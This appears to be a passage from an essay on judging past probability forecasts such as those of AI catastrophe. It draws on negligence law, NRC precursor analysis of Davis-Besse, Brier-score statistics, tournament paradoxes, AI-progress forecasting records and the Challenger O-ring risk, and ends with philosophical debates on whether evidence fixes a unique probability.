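Jaeger's *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* describes a rival to Hand's formula, based on Kant's ethics, which holds that it is wrong to impose a significant risk on other people without their consent. On the strictest version, the cost of the precaution makes no difference. Jaeger gave 1,046 people simple cases that stated all three quantities. They judged defendants more harshly when the precaution was worth its cost, as the formula implies, but they also became harsher as the probability of harm rose, by more than the formula can explain. The two theories differ on how much the cost of a precaution should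 count, but both depend on the risk as it stood before the accident.

The law tells jurors to judge it that way too. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, explain that a jury must assess a precaution by what the defendant should have known at the time, whatever anyone has learned since. Jurors must even disregard the fact that an accident happened, although they wouldn't be in court without it. (In a mock trial that Kamin and Rachlinski ran, people found this hard.)

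English law has a similar rule, which the Court of Appeal applied in the well-known case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). Two men became paralysed after hospital operations in 1947. The hospital had stored glass ampoules of their spinal anaesthetic in carbolic acid, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Doctors generally didn't know about this danger in 1947, though they did by the time of the trial, so the court found no negligence. In 1957 another judge told a jury deciding whether doctors had been negligent in 1954 not to look at 1954 through 1957 spectacles.

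Negligence law is only a partial model, though. A court is supposed to ignore the outcome when it judges a defendant, but it judges only people whose conduct led to harm. Kamin and Rachlinski list damage among the things a plaintiff must prove, so an owner who leaves his barge unattended in a storm and finds it still afloat in the morning won't be sued for negligence.

### Reactors that came close

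The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to estimate how close nuclear power plants came to *core damage* in cases that ended safely. In core damage, the fuel in the reactor overheats and may melt. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates the programme to the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. A review committee had recommended the year before that the NRC make more use of what happened at working plants.

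The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the programme works. Plants send the NRC reports of equipment failures and other unusual events. A laboratory in Idaho screens the reports and drops about 85% of them. For the rest, an analyst changes a computer model of the plant to match what happened. If a pump failed, the analyst marks it as failed. Equipment that worked on the day generally keeps its usual chance of failing, because it might not have worked.

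The model contains *event trees*, which start with a problem such as a burst pipe and branch at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. Some paths end in core damage. The model multiplies the probabilities along each of these paths, then adds the results to get the total probability of core damage. The analyst also considers whether the operators could have repaired something or found another way to cool the reactor.

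If the event could have started an accident, such as a loss of outside power, the result is the probability of core damage given that it happened. If equipment was temporarily not working, the result is the probability of core damage during that time minus what it would have been with all equipment working. The NRC calls the event a *precursor* if the result is at least 1 in a million, an *important* precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a *significant* one at 1 in 1,000. For events that could start an accident, the threshold for a precursor is higher at some plants so that routine shutdowns don't count. A second analyst and a manager check the work, and the plant's owner gets 30 days to comment on any precursor.

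Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Analysts examined 24 of them and found nine precursors, and an inspection found one more. There were 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65% of the total risk.

Some of the older cases came very close to core damage. In 1975 an engineer at Browns Ferry in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled the emergency cooling systems of one reactor. The NRC puts the chance of core damage at 40% for that fire and 30% for a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California. Neither reactor suffered core damage, so a regulator that counted only meltdowns would have recorded both as successes.

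The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio appears seven times on the NRC's list of significant precursors. Its latest entry, from 2002, was still the most recent for any plant as of July 2024. In February 2002, workers inspecting the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel found that several were leaking. The leaking coolant had corroded a hole through the thick steel around one of them. Over an area of about 16.5 square inches, only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the reactor's high-pressure water. That autumn the plant's owner also found that debris could have clogged the drain from which the emergency cooling pumps draw water, and could have wrecked some of the pumps.

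The lining held, and there was no accident. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) works out how likely core damage had been over the previous year. On the most dangerous path, the lid suffers a large break, debris clogs the drain, and the operators fail to get the cooling water flowing again. The NRC put the chance of a large break at 3 in a million per hour, which comes to about 0.026 over the 8,760 hours of a year. It gave the drain a 0.2 chance of clogging, and the operators a 0.8 chance of failing to recover. Multiplying these together gives

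$$0.026 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \approx 0.004.$$

Smaller breaks and other failures brought the total to 0.0062. The NRC subtracted 0.00006, the plant's normal risk for a year, and reported an increase of 0.006, or about 1 in 160. Core damage had been about a hundred times as likely as usual.

To estimate the chance of a break, the NRC asked experts how large the hole that workers found could have been a year earlier, and how fast such holes grow. It then simulated many possible versions of that year and checked whether the lid would have failed in each, rather than considering only whether the hole as found might have burst. Its figures for breaks of all sizes add up to roughly a one in five chance that the lid would have given way somewhere. Most of those breaks would have been small enough for the plant to cope with.

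The drain figure was especially uncertain. A 1975 safety study had put the chance of a clogged drain at 1 in a million, and later models used 1 in 20,000. By 2005 the NRC put it at 1 in 5 for a large break at Davis-Besse. Part of the increase was due to debris found there, but even for a clean drain, the new estimates were at least 200 times the old figure. Yet when the NRC put the old figure back into the calculation, the increase in risk fell only from 0.006 to 0.002. With other plausible assumptions it rose as high as 0.03. The estimate could therefore be several times too high or too low, but the case counted as a significant precursor throughout that range. Because the NRC published each step, anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and see how the result changes.

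The 0.006 figure isn't quite a justified probability, because it relies on facts that nobody had established until later in 2002. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December because of possible cracks in the nozzles. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. The analysis includes a separate calculation for those six weeks that covers only the danger the NRC was worried about at the time, that a cracked nozzle might shoot out of the lid. That added risk was about 6 in a million, a thousand times smaller than 0.006. Part of the gap is due to the shorter period, but even over a full year the nozzle danger alone comes to 5 in 100,000. That is still about 120 times smaller than the 0.006 risk, which includes the hole, the drain and the pumps.

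An engineer who wants to know how dangerous the plant was should use the larger figure. A panel judging the decision to keep it running has to start from the smaller figure, then ask what the owner and the NRC should have known. The nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years, and a thorough inspection could have found the hole sooner.

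## How much outcomes reveal about rare events

Nobody can rerun the years from 2027 to 2040 to count how often a catastrophe would follow, so a judge using outcome resolution has only one result to learn from. How much the judge can learn from it depends on how large the difference in skill between forecasters is compared with the effect of luck.

### Skill and luck in a single score

When the Brier score first came up, $q$ stood for whatever Ana believed. Now let $q$ be the true probability of the event given the evidence in 2027, and assume for the moment that there is such a number. The algebra is the same, so if Ana forecasts $p$, her expected score is

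$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The first term is the square of her error. The second is luck, because the event itself is uncertain and even someone who knew $q$ exactly would expect that penalty. If $q$ is 20%, luck adds 0.16 to both Ana's and Ben's expected penalties, and Ana's error adds another 0.0324 to hers.

Neither of them will get exactly the expected score. *Who has the best probabilities* (MacKay, 2025) gives the actual score as the expected score plus $(1-2p)(y-q)$, in the notation used here, where $y$ is the outcome. This term averages zero and is the only part of the score that depends on the outcome. If $q$ is 20%, it makes Ben's score 0.12 better than expected when there is no catastrophe and 0.48 worse when there is one. Both amounts are much larger than his 0.0324 advantage in expected score.

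Since nobody ever observes $q$, it might seem that outcomes can't show who was closer to it. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, proved that over enough questions they can. Take the difference between two forecasters' squared errors:

$$(p_1-q)^2-(p_2-q)^2=p_1^2-p_2^2-2q(p_1-p_2).$$

The $q^2$ terms have cancelled, so the right-hand side is linear in $q$. Because the outcome $y$ equals $q$ on average, replacing $q$ with $y$ on that side doesn't change its average. The result is the difference between the two Brier scores.

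If $q$ is 20%, Ana's squared error is 0.0324 larger than Ben's. When there is no catastrophe, her score is 0.0396 better than his, and when there is one, it is 0.3204 worse. Weighting these differences by 80% and 20% makes her score 0.0324 worse on average, which matches the difference in squared error. The method is therefore right on average, even though Ana, the worse forecaster, gets the better score four times out of five.

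This result removes one reason for wanting a panel, because with enough questions we can find out which forecaster was closer to $q$ without anyone having to determine $q$. Estimating how far either forecaster was from $q$ is harder, since the luck term no longer cancels. Lai and colleagues can estimate that distance if the events fall into groups with the same probability, as a bank might assume of similar loans, but AI catastrophes don't fall into such groups.

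### One quiet period or one catastrophe

A judge who can't choose between Ana and Ben could treat their forecasts as two rival theories and ask how well each predicted what happened. Ana gave a 98% chance to there being no catastrophe and Ben gave it 80%, so a quiet 2041 favours Ana by

$$\frac{0.98}{0.80}\approx 1.2 \text{ to } 1.$$

A catastrophe would favour Ben by $0.20/0.02$, or 10 to 1. If the judge started by thinking Ana and Ben were equally likely to be right, she would move to 55% for Ana after a quiet 2041, and to 91% for Ben after a catastrophe. The log scores contain the same information, because the gap between two log scores is the logarithm of this ratio.

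When an event doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio between two forecasts gets closer to 1 the rarer the event is. If one forecaster says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 1,000, a period without the event favours the lower forecast by only 1.009 to 1, although the two forecasts differ by a factor of ten.

Evidence from years without the event can add up, though. If Ana and Ben had given their 2% and 20% for each single year, ten years without the event would favour Ana's forecast by about 7.6 to 1. It is fairly easy to tell from outcomes that a forecaster keeps giving high probabilities to things that don't happen, but much harder to tell that a forecaster's low probabilities should have been twice as high.

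Weather forecasters have the same trouble with their rarest events, even though they forecast every day. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a paper on forecasting heavy rain, notes that when an event with a low forecast probability doesn't happen, the forecast may look good only by chance. It tested its forecasts on all of 2024 and still found the evidence limited for rain above 5 mm an hour and weaker for heavier rain.

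### How many questions it takes

We can calculate how many questions are needed to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose two forecasters answer $n$ independent questions. The first always gives probability $p_1$, and the second always gives the true probability, so $p_2=q$. The expected difference between their average Brier scores is then $(p_1-p_2)^2$.

On a single question, the gap changes by $2(p_1-p_2)$ depending on whether the event happens. An outcome that is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise has variance $q(1-q)$, so the gap has variance $4q(1-q)(p_1-p_2)^2$. Averaging over $n$ questions divides this by $n$, and the square root is the *standard error*, the typical size of the luck that remains. If we ask for the expected gap to be 1.645 standard errors,

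$$(p_1-p_2)^2=1.645\times 2|p_1-p_2|\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}},$$

and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{1.645^2\times 4q(1-q)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

With that many questions, the better forecaster has about a 95% chance of getting the better score, but a standard one-sided test at the 5% level would still miss the difference about half the time.

| Forecasts | True probability | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
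| 50% and 60% | 60% | 260 |
| 2% and 20% | 20% | 54 |
| 1% and 2% | 2% | about 2,100 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.2% | about 21,600 |
| 0.004% and 0.008% | 0.008% | about 541,000 |

A tournament could plausibly ask 54 questions like Ana and Ben's if it could find that many independent catastrophes to ask about. The last row covers the careful forecaster and the guesser, who say 8 and 4 in 100,000. In each of the last three rows, one forecaster gives half the true probability, and a sample of the required size would contain about 43 events. We would have to observe about 43 AI catastrophes to tell from outcomes whether the risk of one was 1% or 2%. Switching to the log score helps a little, cutting 2,100 questions to about 1,700.

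Fewer questions are needed if the lower forecast is right, because a 2% event produces less luck than a 20% one. If Ana's 2% is the true probability, the formula gives only seven questions. (The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that is poor for so few questions. With seven, Ana would really come out ahead 87% of the time, and with ten, 98%.)

Even when probabilities are middling, it takes many questions to tell forecasters apart. The Metaculus essay *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulates a perfect forecaster and one who is off by 6.5 percentage points on average. Over 50 questions, the imperfect forecaster gets the better score about 24% of the time. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions.

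In the summer of 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The same comparison gave a clear answer in the second quarter of 2025, when the professionals led by 20 points, so outcomes can reveal large differences in skill on ordinary questions.

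Forecasts of an amount, such as how much rain will fall or how many people will die, face a stricter limit. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, cite a proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, meaning the wrong probabilities for the most extreme values. A forecaster can get the far tail wrong and still expect a score almost as good as the true distribution's. They show that using several scoring rules together doesn't help, and suggest checking directly how often results pass a high threshold, and by how much. This works for the European rainfall data they test it on because there are plenty of wet days.

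Asking about nearer events instead only partly solves the problem. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that it is hard to find short-run questions that can stand in for the long-run outcomes.

### The winner of a large tournament

The more contestants a tournament has, the more likely it is that someone wins by luck. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. The best contestant always gave the true probability, the worst was off by 30 percentage points, and the others were spread evenly between them. Each contestant's errors were randomly too high or too low from question to question.

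The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate of the 300 contestants, and the few most accurate never won. But between any two contestants in this kind of tournament, the more accurate one usually scores better. A contestant who is 5 points more accurate than another gets the better score about 75% of the time, and one who is 10 points more accurate does so about 90% of the time.

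The best contestants don't win, because they all make nearly the same forecasts and so get nearly the same score. The others make different errors, and by chance some of them err mostly in the direction of what happened. Aldous illustrates this with 100 questions whose true probability is 50%. A perfect forecaster answers 50% each time and always scores 25 (lower is better). Someone who picks 40% or 60% at random each time expects to score 26, but has about a 15% chance of beating 25. With 300 such contestants, some will be very lucky, and Aldous would expect a winning score of about 23.

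The paradox depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous made even the best contestant off by 10 or 15 points, more accurate contestants did win more often, though less reliably than one might guess. He also assumed that contestants make independent errors, whereas real forecasters who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction. He quotes the Good Judgment Project's finding that its superforecasters kept up their accuracy for two years across hundreds of questions. One win may well be luck, but it is harder to explain by luck why a group keeps doing well on new questions.

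MacKay followed up Aldous's work with a rule for real tournaments. If forecasters typically differ by 10 percentage points, a lead of 0.02 in average Brier score over 100 questions is about two standard errors, which is enough to be fairly sure that the leader is the better forecaster. MacKay had won the York mathematics department's tournament for the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002, beating a head of department who copied the bookmakers' odds. MacKay concluded that the win was probably luck.

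A prize for coming first also removes the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. Someone who is behind near the end can't win by giving honest probabilities that resemble the leader's, so she has a better chance if she exaggerates. When York switched to the log score, some players took this risk in the last matches, gave zero probability to results that then happened, and finished with a score of minus infinity.

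### Questions that move together

So far the questions have been independent, like separate coin tosses, but most questions about AI are related. If a new training method makes models much better at mathematics, it will probably also raise their scores on programming and science tests and the revenue of the companies that sell them. A forecaster who didn't expect the method will give forecasts that are too low on all of these questions.

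Suppose the score gap between two forecasters has variance $s^2$ on each of $n$ questions, and the gaps on any two questions have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their sum contains $n$ terms of $s^2$, one for each question, and $n(n-1)$ terms of $\rho s^2$, for the pairs. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average gap:

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

With independent questions the variance would be $s^2/n$, so the correlated questions are worth only

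$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.3, that is $100/30.7$, or about 3. Asking more questions hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$. At 0.3, even 10,000 questions are worth no more than about 3.3 independent ones. The 0.3 is only an illustration, but smaller correlations do a lot of damage too. At 0.05, 100 questions are worth about 17. To get the 54 that would separate Ana's 2% from Ben's 20%, however many questions one asked, the correlation would have to be below 0.02.

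Correlation between questions also rewards forecasters who gamble. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of forecasting in 2023 what American politics will look like in 2025, assuming the presidential election is a toss-up. A forecaster who picks a winner and answers every question as if that candidate were sure to be president has a 50% chance of an excellent score on the whole set, and a far better chance of coming first than someone who gives honest probabilities.

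Correlation is hard to avoid just by writing varied questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write 1,499 questions, and wanted them to be diverse partly because correlated questions provide less information. When they had a language model compare pairs of questions on the same topic, it rated 70% of the pairs completely different. But 121 of the questions were about diplomacy in the Gaza war. Two questions can be about different meetings and different governments and still both depend on whether a ceasefire holds.

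### Many misses or one surprise

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, on which they disagreed widely, and also about nearer events. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

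| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How damaging this is depends on how closely the four results were connected. The calculations here treat each column as one person's forecasts. If the results were independent, the superforecasters gave all four a probability of about 1 in 32,000 and the experts about 1 in 500, which favours the experts by roughly 65 to 1. If all four had a single cause, so that the Olympiad gold guaranteed the rest, the joint probabilities were 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, which favours the experts by less than 4 to 1. The actual connection was presumably somewhere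 between these extremes, and the outcomes alone aren't enough to determine where.

Across the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who had studied those events carefully and given them a few per cent would have scored worse than a rule that assumed they wouldn't happen.

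Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after the XPT. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including some of his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

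Not every forecast was too low. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by then, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic about progress.

These could be many unjustified forecasts or one surprise that affected them all. Todd gives some support to the single surprise. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether it would keep up the new pace or return to the old one. His forecasts were often halfway between the two. Suppose a forecaster gave the faster pace a 25% chance, and the evidence supported exactly that. If the faster pace continued, she would look badly wrong on benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, even though she had made no mistake. A judge who counted each miss separately would be counting the same 25% event several times.

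But Todd also admits a mistake he could have avoided at the time. Benchmark scores tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, and he had treated it as a much smaller one. He says he had corrected this mistake and his view of the trend by the end of 2025, and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

The better evidence that the forecasts were unjustified is that forecasters had made the same mistake before. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests from 2021 to 2023 in which forecasters predicted AI benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, with the real scores on benchmarks such as MATH far out in the upper tail of their predictions. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become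 better calibrated, while the superforecasters were still too low. (*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also finds that both groups were too low, but has the experts doing worse.)

Misses spread over several years are better evidence about a forecaster than the same number of misses at one time. A well-calibrated forecaster may be wrong about twenty connected questions in one year. But once she has seen the results and updated, the next result should be above her median about half the time, whatever happened before. If her forecasts keep turning out too low after each round of results, she probably isn't learning enough from them.

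Steinhardt's contests, the XPT and the 2025 forecasts amount to perhaps three surprises if each occasion is counted once, and they aren't fully independent because the XPT overlapped with the contests. A calibrated forecaster would see three independent results all fall in the top tenth of her range about once in a thousand times. If the overlap reduces the three surprises to two, the chance is still only one in a hundred. So superforecasters probably did put too little weight on fast progress in AI benchmarks. The evidence against the experts is weaker, because they gave the XPT results much higher probabilities.

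The 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad may still have been justified in 2022. On that question alone, the gold medal favours the experts' 8.6% over it by less than 4 to 1. A fuller judgment would require examining what the evidence in 2022 showed about AI and mathematics, which is the job of a retrospective panel.

We also can't infer much about catastrophic risks from these results. The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate ones.

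## Whether the evidence supported a single probability

A retrospective panel can find that Ben's forecast was closer than Ana's only if there was a particular probability to compare them both with. "The probability in 2027" could mean at least four things, and a panel that doesn't choose between them may rule on the wrong one.

### Four meanings of a past probability

One candidate is the *physical chance*, the probability of an event given the laws of nature and the complete state of the world. *Retrospective forecasting* gives the example of a uranium atom that we know decayed last year. We can still ask how likely it was to decay, and knowing that it did doesn't change the answer. But nobody knows how much the randomness of atoms affects wars or technologies. If the world is deterministic, the physical chance of every event is 0 or 1, and Ana and Ben were both wrong.

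The question could also be about *informed opinion*, meaning what well-placed people believed at the time. Market prices sometimes record this. In *Victory or Repudiation?*, Weidenmier and Oosterlinck use Confederate bond prices to estimate that European investors gave the South about a 42% chance of winning the Civil War before its defeats at Gettysburg and Vicksburg, and about 15% by the end of 1863. Those investors could have had all the relevant facts and still reasoned badly.

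The *justified probability* is the probability that the evidence supported for someone who reasoned well with the theories of the time. A panel judging a forecaster needs this number.

Finally, the *modern estimate* (my term, as there is no standard one) is the probability that the same evidence supports given today's theories. *Retrospective forecasting* defends it with Bayes' theorem. To learn from history which models to trust, we must work out how probable each model made the events that followed. For the Soviet collapse to count in favour of economists who distrusted central planning, their model must have made a collapse likely given the facts available beforehand. We use today's models because those are the ones we want to test.

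The essay also examines whether Lincoln skilfully won a war that the North was bound to win or recklessly gambled with the Union. To judge this, it uses the justified probability, meaning the one people at the time could have reached from the information and understanding they had.

A modern judge can also cheat by building the outcome into the model. The essay treats this as ordinary *overfitting*, in which a model matches past cases so closely that it is no use for new ones. The usual remedy is to test the model on new cases, but that is hard for a historian whose theory explains why the South had to lose, because there was only one American Civil War. The problem therefore seems more serious than the essay suggests.

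### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. It was the 25th shuttle flight and the first to end in disaster. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from leaking through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31°F, just below freezing, and no shuttle had launched below 53°F before.

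The physical chance of losing Challenger that morning may have been close to 1, given the exact state of the rubber. Nobody can calculate it, and it would be unfair to blame NASA for not knowing it.

Informed opinion about the shuttle's risk varied enormously. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. Outside estimates also differed. According to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, one firm estimated the chance of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 in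 1982, and another analyst estimated it at about 1 in 35 a year later. A panel that ruled on the basis of informed opinion would have to decide whose opinion to count.

To estimate the justified probability, we can start with the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 might be fairer for a mature design, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Anybody at NASA could have calculated in 1985 that, with two boosters on each shuttle, a failure rate of 1 in 50 per booster meant a risk of about 1 in 25 per flight, 4,000 times the managers' figure.

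That was the risk on an ordinary day, and the cold made this launch more dangerous. The night before, engineers and managers argued about whether low temperatures made the O-rings more likely to fail. Three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, later tried to answer the question using only data available that night, from 23 earlier flights. They fitted a standard S-shaped curve to the number of joints with damaged O-rings at each temperature, extended it to 31°F, and used it to estimate at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure. Waiting for a 60°F day would have lowered the estimate to about 2%.

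A 1988 review for the National Research Council shows where the uncertainty lies. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* follows a single joint through the steps of a failure at 31°F, as an illustration. The main ring has a 0.95 chance of eroding. If it erodes, gas has a 0.292 chance of getting past it, and the backup ring then has a 0.286 chance of eroding as well. Let $s$ be the chance that an eroded backup ring fails to seal. The probability that the joint fails is then

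$$0.95\times0.292\times0.286\times s\approx0.079s.$$

The boosters had six such joints, so the probability that at least one fails is

$$1-(1-0.079s)^6.$$

No backup ring had ever failed in flight, so the flight data couldn't determine $s$. The year before, an engineer at the company that made the boosters had said it was a "jump ball" whether a joint would hold in similar circumstances. If we take that literally and set $s$ at 50%, the risk is about 21%. It falls to about 11% with $s$ at 25%, and to about 2% with $s$ at 5%. Two careful analysts could therefore have applied the same method to the same records and reached answers that differed by a factor of about ten.

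Better statistical methods widened the range of plausible answers. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, fitted six models to the O-ring data. Five of them matched the earlier flights about equally well, but at 31°F their average estimates of the chance that a main ring would erode ranged from 54% to 97%. The sixth assumed that temperature made no difference, as some people had argued before the launch, and the data nearly ruled it out. Combining the models gave an average of 88%, the same as Dalal and his colleagues had found with one model, but Draper's 90% interval was wider, running from 33% to 100% instead of 50% to 100%. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, produced several probabilities of O-ring damage, one for each assumed strength of the temperature effect, and left experts to choose among them.

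NASA also made a modern estimate for the shuttle as a whole. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the risk model that NASA had developed over 30 years of flights to the shuttle as it was at earlier dates. The estimated chance of disaster was 1 in 10 for each of the 16 flights up to and including Challenger's last, according to *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011). Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk just before that flight was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have found, which suggests a justified probability of around 1 in 50 for a typical flight.

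Neither figure is quite what a panel would want. Benjamin and colleagues got the lower one by giving the boosters and the falling foam (which destroyed the shuttle Columbia in 2003) the failure rates that NASA assigned them after fixing both problems. An analyst in 1985 who had seen the eroded O-rings might well have estimated a risk higher than 1 in 50. The 1 in 10 figure relies on lessons from the two accidents. Those lessons could count as better theory, which a modern estimate may use, or as later facts, which it may not, and I don't see a clear way to separate the two.

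The outcomes don't help much with this choice. Twenty-four safe flights followed by a loss are almost equally probable whether the risk per flight was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10, because the higher risk makes the loss more likely and the safe flights less likely by nearly the same factor. The same record is about 800 times less probable at the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000.

The rocket record and the 1983 study both pointed to a risk of a few per cent, so people could have known that the managers were badly wrong. The shuttle's programme manager said in 2011 that there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was, which may be true of the 1 in 10 figure.

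### The argument for one right answer

A panel looking for the justified probability still needs to know whether the evidence and theories of the time were enough to determine a single probability. Philosophers use *uniqueness* for the view that a body of evidence makes exactly one response to a claim reasonable, and *permissivism* for the view that it sometimes makes several reasonable.

The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that probability is a logical relation between evidence and a claim, similar to proof but weaker. How probable the evidence makes the claim is therefore objective and doesn't depend on what anyone believes. But Keynes thought that many of these relations have no numerical value. If the barometer is high and the clouds are black, there may be no answer to whether rain is more likely than not. On his view, a panel judging what probability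 was justified beforehand could be wrong to give a number, even though the relation it is trying to assess is objective.

Rudolf Carnap tried to calculate the relation. He described every possible state of a simple world in a formal language and gave each state a weight before considering any evidence. The evidence rules out some states, and the probability of a claim is its share of the remaining weight. The difficulty is choosing the weights. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952) Carnap described a whole family of rules. For an event that has happened $k$ times in $n$ trials, the probability that it happens next time is

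$$\frac{k+\lambda/2}{n+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the rule holds to a starting assumption of 50%. Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. With $\lambda=2$ the formula gives 1 in 26 for the next flight, with $\lambda=1$ it gives 1 in 50, and with $\lambda=0.1$ about 1 in 480. The 24 flights don't determine which $\lambda$ to use, so somebody has to choose it on other grounds.

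Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), keeps the idea of an objective probability but doesn't try to find a formula for it. He takes a person's evidence to be everything she knows. How probable that evidence makes a claim depends on how plausible the competing hypotheses were before any investigation, and Williamson thinks we can reason about this plausibility without defining it exactly. He wants a standard beyond people's actual beliefs because beliefs can be perfectly consistent and still absurd. A NASA manager who believed the risk was 1 in 100,000, and made all his other beliefs consistent with that, would have broken no law of probability.

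Roger White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) argues against the view that the same evidence can justify different beliefs. Suppose the evidence in a trial makes it reasonable to believe that the defendant is guilty and equally reasonable to believe that he is innocent. White asks why a juror should then weigh the evidence, since she could take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random and still end up with a reasonable belief. If we find that ridiculous, we seem to think that weighing the evidence should lead to a particular belief. The same argument applies to Ana and Ben. If 2% and 20% were both reasonable on the evidence of 2027, it is hard to see what either of them gained by studying it.

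### The argument for several

Frank Ramsey replied to Keynes in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, that he couldn't perceive the logical relations Keynes described and doubted that anybody else could. He pointed out that even in the simplest cases, nobody can say what probability "this is red" gives to "that is blue". Ramsey treated probability as a person's degree of belief, which we can measure by the bets she would accept. He allowed people's degrees of belief to differ but required each person's to be consistent, because somebody with inconsistent ones will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

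Reviewing Ramsey's work after his death, Keynes accepted much of this but said Ramsey hadn't explained what distinguishes a *rational* degree of belief from any other. That still seems the best reply, because if consistency were all that mattered, a retrospective panel could never fault the NASA managers.

Bruno de Finetti wrote that probability does not exist, but he also explained why people so often agree on probabilities. If two people think that the order of a series of trials makes no difference, and neither has ruled out any frequency in advance, enough shared results will bring their forecasts together, however far apart they started. Insurers agree closely about house fires because they have seen so many. On de Finetti's account, nothing guarantees agreement about an event that has never happened.

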